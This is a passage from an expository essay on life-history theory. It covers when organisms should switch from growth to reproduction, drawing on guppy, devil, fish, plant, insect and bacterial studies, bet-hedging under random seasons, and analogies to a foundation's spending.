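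Under this rule, the agent should collect the reward now if it always grows more slowly than the discount rate, and wait forever if it always grows faster. These are the only possible answers when both rates are constant and different. For example, a foundation whose endowment grows by 5 percent a year, with a 2 percent chance each year of losing everything, raises the expected value of its future spending by about 35 percent with each decade it waits. A later date is always better, so the foundation has no best date to spend, a problem that needs separate treatment. A best date to stop waiting exists only if growth slows or the hazard rate rises.

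If growth slows because the endowment has become large, the foundation should stop reinvesting when the return on the next pound falls to the hazard rate. It should then spend the income but keep the endowment at that size, because the earlier pounds still earn more than the hazard rate. An adult animal similarly keeps its body and turns its surplus into eggs.

### Guppies above the waterfalls

Biologists have tested the link between mortality and maturity by moving guppies in Trinidad. In the lower parts of some streams, pike cichlids and other fish eat guppies. Waterfalls keep these predators out of the upper parts, where the only other fish is a killifish that sometimes eats guppies. Guppies below the falls die at a higher rate and mature earlier.

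In tributaries of two rivers, researchers moved guppies from below a waterfall to a guppy-free stretch above it (Reznick, Shaw and colleagues, 1997, *Evaluation of the Rate of Evolution in Natural Populations of Guppies*). Years later they collected fish from both places, bred them in the laboratory for two generations, and compared the second generation, so that any differences were probably genetic.

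| River and time since the move | Males' age at maturity: below / above | Females' age at maturity: below / above |
|---|---|---|
| Aripo, 11 years | 48.6 / 58.2 days | 85.6 / 93.5 days |
| El Cedro, 4 years | 60.6 / 72.7 days | 94.1 / 95.5 days |
| El Cedro, 7.5 years | 47.3 / 52.5 days | 75.8 / 80.4 days |

The Aripo comparison used between 22 and 30 fish of each sex from each site, and the El Cedro comparisons used more. In the Aripo, the transplanted guppies' descendants also matured at a larger size, with females weighing 189 mg instead of 162 mg. The El Cedro females did not mature significantly later after four years, and the delay after seven and a half years was only marginally significant. All the changes were in the direction the stopping rule predicts for a lower hazard rate, and the clearest took only 11 years, or about 18 generations.

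When researchers marked and recaptured guppies in 14 populations, they found that the extra deaths below the falls were spread evenly across all sizes. They had thought that the predators mainly ate large adults, which would favour breeding early. In the simplest version of the theory, evenly spread extra deaths should have no effect on the age at maturity.

### When extra deaths change nothing

This is because $r$ and $\mu$ appear only as a sum in the Euler–Lotka equation above. If the hazard rate rises by 5 percentage points at every age and nothing else changes, $r$ falls by exactly 5 points. The discount rate $r + \mu$ stays the same, and so does the best age at maturity. The worked example gave a different answer because it kept $r$ at zero while the hazard rate rose.

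Crowding may hold $r$ near zero in a real population, but the result depends on how crowding limits population growth. In *Density-dependence interacts with extrinsic mortality in shaping life histories*, Dańko, Burger and Kozłowski (2017) modelled animals that grow until maturity, then reproduce, and devote a constant share of their resources to repairing their bodies. They looked for the evolutionarily stable strategy, the combination of age at maturity and share devoted to repair that no rare alternative could beat. They then added the same extra mortality at every age.

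| What crowding reduces | Effect of extra mortality on age at maturity |
|---|---|
| Fertility, or survival of the young | Earlier |
| Survival, equally at all ages | None |
| Survival, mainly of older animals | Later |
| Growth and egg production, equally at all ages | Later |
| Growth and egg production, mainly of the young | Earlier, but at a larger size |

In all these cases, extra deaths make the population smaller and so reduce crowding. If crowding kills animals of all ages equally, the population shrinks until the death rate from crowding has fallen by as much as predators raised it, and each animal faces the same total hazard rate as before.

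If crowding reduces fertility, a smaller population lets every animal have proportionally more offspring. This doesn't change which schedule is best, as with the plants in the model by Vaupel and colleagues. Nothing therefore offsets the higher hazard rate, and animals should mature earlier. Crowding that kills the young has the same effect, because losing half of the young is the same as having half as many.

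If crowding limits the population by reducing food, the survivors of extra predation eat better and grow faster. Suppose that in the worked example the hazard rate rises from 0.05 to 0.10 and the population shrinks until lifetime output returns to 386. Food intake at a given size must then rise by about 56 percent. The best adult size increases from 625 to about 1,160, whereas it would fall to 198 if food intake stayed the same. The animals still mature earlier, at about 16 years. Dańko and colleagues, who use a different production curve, find that maturity also comes later when food shortage affects all ages equally.

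They add that some evidence suggests crowding most often affects fertility or the survival of the young. If so, the usual prediction that higher mortality leads to earlier maturity should hold in many species, though not all.

A later guppy experiment fits this account. Reznick, Bassar and colleagues (2019, *Eco-Evolutionary Feedbacks Predict the Time Course of Rapid Life-History Evolution*) introduced guppies from a high-predation site into four streams that had neither guppies nor their main predators. They caught and counted the fish every month, and each year they compared the ages at which males from these streams and males from the original site matured in the laboratory. If lower mortality alone had caused the males to evolve, they should have evolved fastest at the start.

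The guppies began maturing at a later age only after two or three years, when the streams had become crowded. In two of the streams, the researchers had introduced guppies at three to six times the density of the others. Those populations peaked a year earlier, and the shift to later maturity also appeared a year earlier.

The stopping rule can explain the delay. Right after the move, the hazard rate $\mu$ fell, but the population growth rate $r$ rose to about 6 percent a month in three streams and almost 25 percent in the fourth. These changes would roughly cancel out, leaving little reason to mature later. As food ran short and the population stopped growing, $r$ returned to around zero while $\mu$ stayed low, so the discount rate fell and waiting became worthwhile. Crowding in these streams reduces births or the survival of the young, which is the case where lower mortality should lead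 to later maturity.

Selection for later maturity might instead have started immediately but been too weak to detect at first. Reznick and colleagues argue against one version of this explanation, in which the introduced fish were so poorly suited to the new streams that small changes in maturity made little difference. Such fish should have struggled, but their numbers rose from the start. The experiment covers only males from one original population, in four streams of the same river system.

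### Tasmanian devils and fished populations

Tasmanian devils began to breed earlier after a contagious facial cancer spread among them. In affected populations, almost all devils die within a year of maturing and first mating. According to research cited in the review *The ecology and evolution of wildlife cancers*, the share of females that could breed in their first year rose 16-fold at several diseased sites.

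The stopping rule predicts earlier breeding if the danger rises with age, because a female who waits until she is two may die before raising any young. The prediction is weaker if females catch the disease through mating, since breeding earlier would mean catching it earlier.

The change may not be genetic either. When most adults die, the survivors have more food and may reach breeding condition sooner. *Life-history trade-offs and reproductive strategies in Tasmanian devils following disease-induced population decline* uses 18 years of capture records from the Freycinet Peninsula. About 40 percent of females there bred at age one, and that share did not increase between 2003 and 2021. Heavier females were more likely to breed. Both findings fit a rapid response to extra food at least as well as they fit continuing evolution. Evolution could also have reached a limit, if many young females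 can't grow fast enough to breed at age one.

Fishing also adds to mortality, and *Size‐selective fishing and the potential for fisheries‐induced evolution in lake whitefish* (Morbey and Mema, 2018) cites evidence that it can change fish life histories quickly enough for researchers to observe. Again, these changes may not be evolutionary, because fish in a depleted stock may have more food, grow faster and mature earlier without any genetic change. Biologists therefore plot size against age at maturity for fish that grow at different rates. Faster growth moves fish along the resulting curve, while a shift in the curve itself suggests evolution.

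The type of net also affects whether fishing favours early maturity. Trawl nets catch fish above a certain size, and in models of Atlantic cod they consistently favour early maturity. Gill nets mostly catch fish in a middle range of sizes, so a fish has a reason to keep growing until it is past that range and safer. In Morbey and Mema's model of whitefish in Lake Huron, gill nets with a small mesh could keep a population from evolving earlier maturity, but only if fishing was light and the fish grew quickly. The model predicts which changes fishing should favour, but leaves out the effect of crowding on growth.

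Comparisons between species also support the general pattern. *Life history optimisation drives latitudinal gradients and responses to global change* (Álvarez-Noriega, White and colleagues, 2023) compiles data on marine fish worldwide. From the equator to 60 degrees latitude, natural mortality falls from 0.85 to 0.17 a year, and the age at which half the fish are mature rises from 0.76 to 5.87 years. The paper's model predicted a rise from under one year to 12.1 years, so it got the direction right but overestimated the age at high latitudes. The comparison can't establish that lower mortality causes later maturity, because temperature, light and predators also vary with latitude, and breeding early may itself make fish die younger.

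The evidence suggests that higher mortality should bring maturity forward when it raises the discount rate for an animal that waits and better growth among the survivors doesn't outweigh this. To predict the change, we need to know which ages the extra deaths affect and how crowding limits the population, as well as the number of deaths.

For an agent that leaves no descendants, $r$ is not part of the discount rate, so a fall in $r$ can't offset a higher hazard rate. With the same investments available, the agent should stop accumulating sooner in a more dangerous world. This could change if the danger also ruins other investors and leaves better opportunities for the survivors. The survivors might then do best to grow larger than before, like fish that have more food because fewer fish remain in the lake.

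## Gradual and repeated switching

European beech trees go on growing after they first make nuts. In data that Wenk and Falster collected, beeches began to reproduce at a height of about 15 metres. They put 9 percent of their surplus energy into reproduction at first, and never more than about 43 percent. The models so far don't allow this, because an organism in them either grows or breeds, and once it breeds it only replaces what it loses.

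Wenk and Falster searched the literature for studies that measured perennial plants' allocation to reproduction at several sizes or ages. They could assign a shape to 21 schedules, a few of them from different populations of the same species.

| How the share going to reproduction changes | Schedules |
|---|---|
| Jumps from nothing to everything | 2 |
| Reaches its maximum within a few years | 3 |
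| Rises slowly to a plateau | 8 |
| Keeps rising throughout life | 5 |
| Rises, then falls late in life | 3 |

The two plants in the first row are trees that flower once and die. Several hundred other species do the same, so the table doesn't show how common each schedule is. Wenk and Falster classified the shapes by eye, and most of the studies left out some reproductive tissue, such as shed flowers. But neither problem could make a tree that had stopped growing appear to grow. Some fish also seem to shift gradually. Johansson and colleagues cite estimates for Atlantic species in which energy for reproduction rises faster with body size than total surplus energy does.

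The linear model gives a single switch because each gram put into reproduction yields the same number of offspring, however much the organism is already investing. If the yield per gram depends on the rate of investment, growing and reproducing at the same time can be best.

### Diminishing returns

Let $c$ be the energy an organism puts into reproduction per year, and $\phi(c)$ the resulting number of surviving offspring. In the linear model $\phi$ is a straight line, but in nature it often flattens as $c$ increases. Eggs from the same mother may compete for food, and a water flea's brood chamber can hold only a limited number of eggs. In one species of cactus, insects cause a larger share of the flowers to abort when the plant puts more into reproduction.

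Tannira and Bettencourt measure this flattening by

$$\eta = -\frac{c\,\phi''(c)}{\phi'(c)}.$$

If the organism spends 1 percent more on reproduction, the value of the next gram falls by about $\eta$ percent. When returns are linear, $\eta = 0$.

To find the best schedule, suppose the organism takes one gram from this year's eggs, adds it to its body and converts the proceeds into eggs slightly later. Three things happen in the meantime:

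- The gram grows at the rate $P'(w)$, the extra surplus that one more gram of body produces.
- Its value falls at the discount rate $r + \mu$.
- If reproductive spending is rising at the proportional rate $\dot c/c$, each gram of eggs will be worth less by then, and this reduces the gram's value at a further rate $\eta\,\dot c/c$.

On the best schedule the organism can't gain by moving the gram in either direction, so these effects cancel out:

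$$\frac{\dot c}{c} = \frac{P'(w) - r - \mu}{\eta}.$$

In words, reproductive spending should rise for as long as another gram of body mass raises production by more than the discount rate. The larger $\eta$ is, the more slowly spending should rise. Economists use an equation of the same form for saving. When $\eta$ is zero, the organism should switch abruptly at the size where $P'(w) = r + \mu$, as before.

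In the earlier example, where $\eta$ was zero, an animal with a hazard rate of 5 percent a year did best to grow to a size of 625 and then put everything into eggs. Suppose instead that it must lay sixteen times as many eggs in a year to have twice as many surviving young. Then $\phi$ is proportional to $c^{1/4}$ and $\eta$ is 3/4. The solution to the equation for these numbers is $c = 0.1w$, so the animal should lay a tenth of its body mass in eggs every year.

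| Body mass | Eggs per year | Share of surplus going to eggs | Age at this size | Age if it only grew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 11% | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.6 | 25% | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| 81 | 8.1 | 43% | 13.9 | 10.1 |
| 256 | 25.6 | 67% | 27.7 | 16.2 |
| 625 | 62.5 | 100% | approached but never reached | 23.5 |

The animal still grows toward a size of 625, because $\eta$ has no effect once spending has stopped changing. Diminishing returns alter only how it gets there. If it waited until 625 to breed, it would leave about half as many surviving young as on the gradual schedule. If it switched all at once at 39, the best size for a single switch, it would still leave about 24 percent fewer than on the gradual schedule.

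Newborns unrealistically lay eggs in this model because the formula makes the first tiny investment in eggs almost infinitely productive. Johansson and colleagues avoid this in their own model by capping the number of offspring per unit of energy, so an organism may go through a period of pure growth before it reproduces.

Shade also causes diminishing returns, but it didn't produce a mixture in the annual plant. Shade reduces what a large plant gains from another leaf, but at any moment each gram of sugar still makes the same amount of leaf or the same amount of seed. Diminishing returns produce a mixture only if the yield from each gram falls as the organism puts more into one use at that moment.

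### Accelerating returns and the cost of starting

Some organisms get more offspring per gram when they spend more on reproduction. Pollinators prefer the larger flowers of yuccas and their relatives, and animals carry away a larger proportion of a hawthorn's seeds when it has more fruit. Returns like these favour a sharp switch from growth to reproduction, because a plant that spends only a little on reproduction gets very few offspring.

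A fixed energy requirement for each breeding attempt has much the same effect. Suppose a fish must use 10 units of energy to reach its spawning ground, after which each further unit makes one unit of eggs. If it uses 20 units in one year, it gets 10 units of eggs, but if it uses 10 units in each of two years, it gets none. When Johansson and colleagues added such a requirement to their model, the best schedules were very similar to those under accelerating returns.

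For many organisms, reproduction requires an initial investment and then brings diminishing returns. Tannira and Bettencourt note that the best schedule is then to grow first, start reproducing abruptly at a threshold size, and increase reproduction gradually afterwards.

Breeding can also kill the parent, and how this danger rises with reproductive effort matters as much as how the number of offspring does. A fish's ovaries or testes may do little harm while they are small, but threaten its survival once they crowd its other organs. Because the danger rises faster and faster as these organs enlarge, the fish has a reason to breed moderately and keep growing. A fish that migrates to breed faces most of the danger before it lays its first egg, so once it has made the journey, it should lay as many eggs as it can.

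### Twelve schedules

Johansson and colleagues worked out what happens when these effects combine. With $u$ as the share of surplus energy $E$ that goes to reproduction, the hazard rate and the rate of producing offspring in their model are

$$q(u) = c_1 + c_2u^{k_q}, \qquad b = c_3(uE)^{k_b},$$

with the cap on $b$ already mentioned. If $k_b$ is below 1, reproduction has diminishing returns, and if it is above 1, the returns accelerate. If $k_q$ is above 1, each increase in the share adds more danger than the last. Johansson and colleagues then computed the schedule with the highest lifetime reproductive success for many values of the two exponents.

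| | Diminishing returns in offspring ($k_b < 1$) | Accelerating returns in offspring ($k_b > 1$) |
|---|---|---|
| **Danger rises faster and faster ($k_q > 1$)** | Gradual increase | May combine a jump with a gradual increase |
| **Danger rises more and more slowly ($k_q < 1$)** | May combine a jump with a gradual increase | One abrupt switch |

This follows from the shape of the curve that plots net benefit against $u$ at a given size, where net benefit is what remains after subtracting lost growth and lost survival. If the curve is an arch, the best $u$ can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and it rises gradually as further growth becomes less valuable. If the curve sags in the middle, its highest point is always at one end, so the best $u$ jumps from 0 to 1. If the curve sags at low $u$ and arches at high $u$, the best $u$ jumps to an intermediate value and then rises gradually.

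Johansson and colleagues also varied the other parameters and found twelve types of schedule. Reproduction can begin in three ways: with a jump, with a rise that speeds up as the organism gets larger, or with a rise that slows down. It can then approach its final level in four ways: the same three, or a slowing rise that never reaches 100 percent. Every combination is best under some conditions. The cap on offspring per unit of energy mainly affects the beginning, and $k_q$ mainly affects the ending.

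The shapes that Wenk and Falster observed match only four of the twelve. Johansson and colleagues' model can't produce a share that falls late in life, but another model they cite does, by letting damage build up in the body. Different causes can also produce the same shape. A jump followed by a gradual rise could result from a penalty for starting, but it can also be the best response to seasons of uncertain length.

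The model makes one prediction that biologists could test without measuring these curves. Among species with a single abrupt switch, a larger $k_b$ makes it best to switch later, which increases both body size and lifespan. Body size and lifespan should therefore be closely correlated in these species, but not in species that shift gradually. Johansson and colleagues suggest this test for future work.

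### Storage between years

Most of the plant measurements above are yearly totals, which can hide abrupt switches. For example, a perennial that makes only leaves in spring and only seeds in summer has a mixed allocation for the year.

*Optimal allocation patterns and optimal seed mass of a perennial plant* (Mironchenko and Kozłowski, 2011) models a plant of this kind. New sugar first goes into storage, and the plant can leave it there or use it for leaves or seeds. As in the annual model, the plant should put everything into whichever use has the highest shadow price at that moment. Dividing resources between uses could be best only if their prices stayed equal for some time, which would need a very particular climate.

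In one example, the plant lives for eight years and only grows for the first few. After that it repeats a yearly cycle. It regrows leaves from storage shortly before the bad season ends, adds more leaves, switches abruptly to making seeds, and then switches just as abruptly to filling its storage for the winter. The best pattern depends on what the plant is likely to lose.

| Losses | Best pattern |
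|---|---|
| No loss from storage and no risk of early death | Save every year and flower once, at the end of life |
| Moderate storage losses, or a constant risk of death | Grow for some years, then flower every year |
| Heavy storage losses but light leaf losses | Keep leaves through the winter and store almost nothing |
| Storage losses that rise steeply with age | Flower once, early, using everything in storage |
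| Heavy, repeated leaf losses in an annual | Alternate between leaves and seeds several times |

In the first row, the plant gains nothing by flowering early because its stored sugar is safe and can still become seed later. Any steady risk to the sugar or the plant can make it better to reproduce every year instead of once at the end.

The fourth row may explain why some perennials flower only once. Mironchenko and Kozłowski cite evidence that flowering attracts enemies. The caterpillars of one moth eat ragwort, and flowering ragwort plants carry twice as many of its egg batches as non-flowering ones. A root weevil attacks almost every hound's-tongue plant that sets seed and almost none of the others. If flowering puts a plant's whole store at risk, the plant may as well use all of it the first time it flowers.

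The last row reproduces a result that David King and Jonathan Roughgarden published in 1982. A leaf made just before heavy grazing won't last long enough to replace the resources used to make it, so the plant should make seeds instead. When the grazing eases, the plant should make leaves again. Without leaf losses, an annual in Mironchenko and Kozłowski's model never switches back from seeds to leaves.

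Perennials can also skip breeding in some years. Johansson and colleagues describe a model by Klinkhamer, Kubo and Iwasa in which breeding at all is dangerous but breeding more adds little danger. A perennial that can store resources should then breed only in certain years and save in between. If few plants survive their first breeding year, most will in practice switch from saving to breeding only once.

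### Plants that need more than one thing

In Cohen's model the plant has one resource, and a gram of it always makes a gram of leaf. McMorris and Ledder model an annual plant that also needs nitrogen for its shoots and roots. Its best schedule has up to four phases. The plant first grows whichever of its shoots or roots is too small, then both, then shoots and fruit together, and finally only fruit.

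The mixture is best in the third phase because roots no longer have time to repay their cost. The nitrogen supply is therefore fixed, and each extra unit of carbon sent to the shoots makes less new shoot than the one before. Write $z$ for the ratio of carbon to nitrogen reaching the shoots, scaled so that $z = 1$ is the ratio in shoot tissue. The next unit of carbon then makes

$$G'(z) = \frac{1 + 2z}{(1 + z + z^2)^2}$$

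units of shoot. This is close to 1 when carbon is scarce but only 1/3 when $z = 1$. If $\lambda_S$ is the amount of fruit that one more unit of shoot would eventually produce, the plant should divide its carbon so that $\lambda_S G'(z) = 1$.

In McMorris and Ledder's simulations, the season lasts 10 units of time and each unit of shoot supplies one unit of carbon per unit of time. At time 7, a unit of shoot is worth three units of fruit. Cohen's plant would then put everything into leaves, but this plant should send carbon to its shoots only until $z$ reaches 1, and put the rest into fruit. The shoots' share falls as their value falls, and reaches zero at time 9. McMorris and Ledder also interrupted the mixed phase at ten different times with a brief spell of shoot growth alone, and every interruption reduced the final yield.

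McMorris and Ledder chose a nitrogen requirement that exaggerates the length of the phases, so the simulations don't predict how long a real plant's mixed phase would last. The assumption that fruit needs no nitrogen suits plants with small seeds in large, sugary fruit, but not most annuals. They still expect a mixed phase if fruit does need nitrogen, although it might involve roots instead of shoots.

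In an earlier paper, *Annual Plant Life Histories and the Paradigm of Resource Allocation*, Fox (1992) goes further, arguing that the all-or-nothing prediction comes from treating growth and reproduction as independent compartments, and that it survives when modellers relax most of their other simplifications. The prediction would hold in a real plant only if leaf buds and flower buds never drew on its sugar at the same time, and if the organs that accompany flowers, such as adjacent stem segments and small leaves, never produced more sugar than they used. Fox thinks many plants don't meet these conditions.

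Plants grow by adding modules, each typically with a piece of stem, a leaf and a bud. A plant that needs a new piece of stem to carry a flower may get some green tissue with it, and that tissue makes sugar. The plant then can't put everything into reproduction, even if that would be best. Fox concludes that models of annual plants may need to include the rules of plant development as well as resource budgets. Flowering plants are therefore a weaker test of the linear model, since a gradual change from growth to reproduction may reflect how plants are built rather than what their resources are worth.

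### How sharp are real switches?

A plant that switches slightly gradually loses very little seed, so the lack of a perfectly sharp switch is not good evidence against the linear model either. Cohen's plant in the hundred-day example did best to switch on day 90. If it instead steadily reduced the share going to leaves, from all of it on day 85 to none on day 95, it would lose only about 4 percent of its seed. If the change took five days, centred on day 90, it would lose about 1 percent. Mironchenko and Kozłowski found that in their model, too, leaving sugar in storage a little longer barely reduces fitness, and they don't expect strictly abrupt switches in nature. A changeover that takes up a large part of the season is much better evidence against the linear model.

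Annual insect colonies have provided the most direct comparison between predicted and observed switching. Macevicz and Oster's model predicts an abrupt switch from workers to sexuals, but according to *Adaptive dynamic resource allocation in annual eusocial insects*, field studies have reported gradual shifts in wasps, bumblebees and sweat bees. In the paper's main example, the Würzburg sweat bee, researchers followed five colonies day by day and found that raising workers overlapped broadly with raising sexuals. Following individual colonies matters because an average over many colonies would look gradual even if each switched abruptly on its own date.

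Other biologists still describe the switch as abrupt. *Gyne production is regulated by the brood in a social bee* (2025) gives bumblebees and social wasps as examples of bang-bang allocation, and contrasts them with honeybees and many ants, whose colonies last for years and alternate between raising workers and sexuals. *How competition between overlapping generations can influence optimal egg-laying strategies* (2023) also uses a one-step switch in a model based on bumblebees, but only to keep the model simple. The Würzburg observations are better evidence than either paper, although five colonies of one bee species can't establish whether the switch is abrupt in wasps and bumblebees.

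According to the day-by-day study, moderate variation in season length doesn't explain the bees' gradual shift. Besides crowding, the study suggests conflict between the queen and her workers as a possible cause. If conflict is the cause, the mixture may be a compromise between the queen and workers, who would each prefer a different switch date, and may not be the best schedule for either.

The linear model works better for the gut of young mice. The intestinal lining contains small pits called crypts, where stem cells produce the other cells of the lining. A stem cell can divide symmetrically into two stem cells, or asymmetrically into one stem cell and one cell of another type. Suppose a crypt starts with one stem cell and needs 16 stem cells and 160 others, and that only stem cells divide. If it makes all its stem cells first, it needs 14 rounds of division: 4 for the stem cells and 10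 for the others. If it pauses at 8 stem cells to make other cells for four rounds, then goes back to making stem cells, it needs 16 rounds.

The aim here is to finish as early as possible, whereas the plant's was to produce as much as possible by a fixed date. *Optimization and control in bacterial Lag phase* compares the solution to a lift that reaches another floor fastest by accelerating and then braking as hard as it can. In 2012 Shalev Itzkovitz, Alexander van Oudenaarden and colleagues calculated that crypts should switch abruptly from symmetric to asymmetric divisions. In infant mice they then found small crypts made up entirely of stem cells and larger ones in which stem cells were a minority. The review *Optimality as a framework for understanding developmental robustness* (2026) cites the work as an example of bang-bang control in development. The linear model suits crypts well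 because each dividing stem cell adds one cell, of either kind, however many others are dividing.

The bacterium *Chlamydia trachomatis* switches sharply in one sense and gradually in another. Inside a human cell, it takes a form that can divide but can't infect other cells. To spread, it must convert into a second form that can. *Replication-dependent size reduction precedes differentiation in Chlamydia trachomatis* (2018) reports that division begins 9 to 12 hours after infection and produces several hundred to a thousand bacteria. The first conversions appear at about 24 hours, and the cycle ends at 40 to 48 hours, when the infectious bacteria leave the cell.

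The early hours fit the prediction well, since the bacteria only multiply. But they then convert at different times, so dividing and infectious forms coexist for up to 24 hours, or about half the cycle. The population's allocation therefore changes gradually, even though each bacterium switches completely. The signals that control conversion are unknown, according to *Statistical analysis supports the size control mechanism of Chlamydia development* (2025). Size may be involved, since the dividing bacteria get smaller before they convert. If each one converts when it becomes small enough, the spread in timing could result from differences in size and offer no advantage itself.

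### What would make an agent spend gradually

For an agent that can spend its stock on things it values, $\phi(c)$ becomes the value it gets from spending $c$ in a year. Its spending should be gradual if the first pound each year achieves much more than the last. A foundation that pays for concerts in one town is probably in this position, because the fiftieth concert of the year draws a smaller audience than the first few. It would do better to pay for some concerts every year than to wait decades and then pay for hundreds at once.

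Diminishing returns lead to gradual spending only if they apply to each year's spending and not just to the lifetime total. Suppose the trustees want to preserve as many old recordings as possible, and care less about each additional one. If they can do the work at any time and at the same cost, a recording preserved this year counts the same as one preserved in fifty years. They should therefore aim for the largest total, which again means switching once, late. The same is true of any goal that the agent can complete in any order and at any time. Gradual spending suits goals that must be met afresh each year, such as feeding people or keeping an orchestra going.

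A limit on the rate of spending, such as a shortage of musicians, also produces a mixture of saving and spending, because the foundation can keep reinvesting the money it can't yet spend. Large indivisible projects have the opposite effect. An agent that wants a concert hall gets nothing from a tenth of one, so it should save, build the hall and then perhaps save for another, like a plant that flowers only in certain years.

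The best timing also depends on how danger rises with spending. If modest spending goes unnoticed but heavy spending exposes the agent, it should spend moderately over a long period. If any spending reveals its wealth to thieves, most of the danger comes with the first pound, so it has reason to wait and then spend heavily.

Strongly diminishing returns can justify some spending even when investment is very productive. In the worked example, an extra gram of body yields a newborn 65 percent a year, yet the newborn should still put 11 percent of its surplus into eggs. An agent with similar goals would never only accumulate, but it would grow more slowly than one that did. The animal that breeds from birth takes almost 28 years to reach a size of 256, while one that only grows takes 16. For an agent with rivals, the harm from that delay could outweigh the benefit of spending early.

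## Seasons of unpredictable length and bet-hedging

The plant in Cohen's growth model faces a frost on the same date every year. Real frosts and droughts vary in timing, and a schedule of growth and reproduction that does well in a typical year may produce no seeds in a bad one. One such year can wipe out the gains of any number of good years, because a lineage's long-term growth is the product of its yearly growth rates, not their sum.

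Suppose each seed leaves 10 seeds in a good year and 0.4 in a bad one, and the two kinds of year alternate. Over two years the lineage grows by a factor of 10 × 0.4 = 4, which is the same as doubling every year. The ordinary average of 10 and 0.4 is 5.2, far more than the lineage achieves. The right figure is the geometric mean, which for $n$ yearly factors is

$$(f_1 \times f_2 \times \cdots \times f_n)^{1/n}.$$

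Geometric mean fitness is a lineage's long-run growth factor over good and bad years. If the growth factor for any one year is zero, the product of all the yearly factors is zero, and the lineage has died out.

Levien, Min and colleagues (2020), in *Non-genetic variability*, give an approximation that shows how variation slows growth:

$$\text{average of } \ln f \;\approx\; \ln(\text{average } f) - \frac{\text{variance of } f}{2\,(\text{average } f)^2}.$$

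A lineage can therefore grow faster in the long run by having a lower average but less variation, a strategy biologists call bet-hedging. The approximation is accurate only when variation is modest. For a lineage that leaves either 2 seeds or none, with equal probability, it gives a growth factor of about 0.61, but the true value is zero.

### Seeds that stay in the ground

The best-known example of bet-hedging involves germination. In a desert, many seeds of annual plants stay dormant in the soil even when there is enough rain for them to sprout. Dan Cohen's *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment* (1966) explained how this could pay. Each year a fraction $G$ of the seeds germinates. In a good year, which has probability $P$, each of these yields $Y$ new seeds, and in a bad year they all die. Dormant seeds survive to the next year with probability $s$. In the version that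 Clauss and Venable (2000), in *Seed Germination in Desert Annuals*, use, the long-run growth factor is

$$W = \left[s(1-G) + YG\right]^{P} \times \left[s(1-G)\right]^{1-P}.$$

The fraction that makes $W$ largest is

$$G^* = \frac{PY - s}{Y - s}.$$

If a good year yields many seeds, the optimal fraction of seeds to germinate each year, $G^*$, is close to the probability of a good year, $P$. For example, if good rain comes in three years out of ten, about three tenths of a plant's seeds should germinate each year.

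For a small example, let good and bad years be equally likely, with $Y = 10$ and $s = 0.9$.

| Share germinating | Growth in a good year | Growth in a bad year | Average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 20% | 2.72 | 0.72 | 1.72 | 1.40 |
| 45% | 5.00 | 0.50 | 2.75 | 1.57 |
| 90% | 9.09 | 0.09 | 4.59 | 0.90 |
| 100% | 10.00 | 0.00 | 5.00 | 0.00 |

The average keeps rising as more seeds germinate, but the geometric mean peaks when 45 percent germinate. A lineage in which 90 percent germinate has an average of 4.59, yet in the long run it shrinks by a tenth a year, no better than a lineage whose seeds never germinate.

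### A frost on day 80 or day 100

By the same reasoning, an unpredictable season changes the best switch date in the growth model. Suppose the plant from the hundred-day example, with $k = 0.1$ per day, faces a season that lasts either 80 or 100 days with equal chances. If the length were known in advance, the best switch date would be day 70 for the shorter season and day 90 for the longer one.

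| Switch from growth to seed | Seed in a short year | Seed in a long year | Average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 70 | 1,097 | 3,290 | 2,193 | 1,900 |
| Just before day 74 | 990 | 4,210 | 2,600 | 2,040 |
| Day 78 | 488 | 5,369 | 2,929 | 1,619 |
| Day 90 | 0 | 8,103 | 4,050 | 0 |

Switching on day 90 gives the highest average, about 4,050 units, but the lineage dies out in the first short year. The geometric mean is highest for a switch near day 74. One more day of growth raises the yield by 10 percent in both kinds of year, but it also uses up a day of seed production in both. At the best date $t$ these effects balance:

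$$\frac{1}{80 - t} + \frac{1}{100 - t} = 2k = 0.2.$$

The first term dominates because a short year leaves so few days to make seed. The best date is therefore only four days later than if every year were short.

The plant could do better still if it could start growing again. Once it has survived day 80, it has twenty safe days left, so it should put everything back into leaves until day 90 and then make seed until the frost. This raises the yield in long years to about 5,470 and the geometric mean to about 2,310. With more possible frost dates, the best plan is to make seed before each date and leaves after it. If the frost could come on any day, this alternation becomes a steady mixture of growth and seed production.

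### Graded growth in random seasons

King and Roughgarden found this mixture in *Graded allocation between vegetative and reproductive growth for annual plants* (1982). They looked for the schedule with the highest geometric mean yield when season length is random. They used Cohen's model of the plant, in which returns are linear at every moment, so the mixture does not come from the diminishing returns that produce one in a fixed season.

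Amir and Cohen (1990), in *Optimal reproductive efforts and the timing of reproduction of annual plants*, compared two quantities that selection might maximise. If selection maximises the expected yield, an abrupt switch is still best in a random environment. If it maximises the expected logarithm of the yield, which amounts to maximising the geometric mean, the best plan usually includes a long period of growing and reproducing at once. This plan lowers the average yield, but also the variation in yield and the risk of extinction. If the environment doesn't vary, the best plan is again an abrupt switch. Amir and Cohen assumed that conditions at one time don't affect conditions later. De Lara (2006), in *Mum, why do you keep on growing?*, relaxed this assumption.

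Koshkin, Zalles and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal allocation in annual plants with density dependent fitness*, extend King and Roughgarden's solution and give enough detail to work out an example. Let $k$ be 0.1 per day again, and suppose the frost is equally likely on any day from day 40 to day 100. To maximise the geometric mean, the plant should grow until about day 39 and then make only seed for two days, so that an early frost doesn't leave it with nothing. From day 41 it should mix the two, putting a fraction

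$$u = 1 - \frac{\text{seed mass}}{\text{body mass}}$$

of its new material into growth. This fraction falls from 79 percent to 44 percent by day 72, when the plant should switch entirely to seed. While the mixture lasts, its stock of seed increases by 10 percent a day, as fast as its body would if it did nothing but grow.

| Schedule | Years with no seed | Average seed | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
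| Switch on day 80 | Two in three | 994 | 0 |
| Switch just before day 40 | None | 162 | 121 |
| Graded, as above | None | 405 | 162 |

The schedule in the first row maximizes expected yield but fails in most years. The second has the highest geometric mean of any schedule with a single switch. The graded schedule's geometric mean is about a third higher because the plant keeps growing while it builds up its reserve of seed.

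Koshkin and colleagues think the two days of pure seed are an artefact of the sharp boundary between safe and dangerous days. In a more realistic season, the plant would probably go straight from growth to the mixture. They also prove that the mixture is always best if the frost date varies widely enough, in this example over at least 34 days. Unpredictable season length can therefore explain some of the gradual schedules biologists observe, but it explains them less well where season length varies little.

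### Risks that average out

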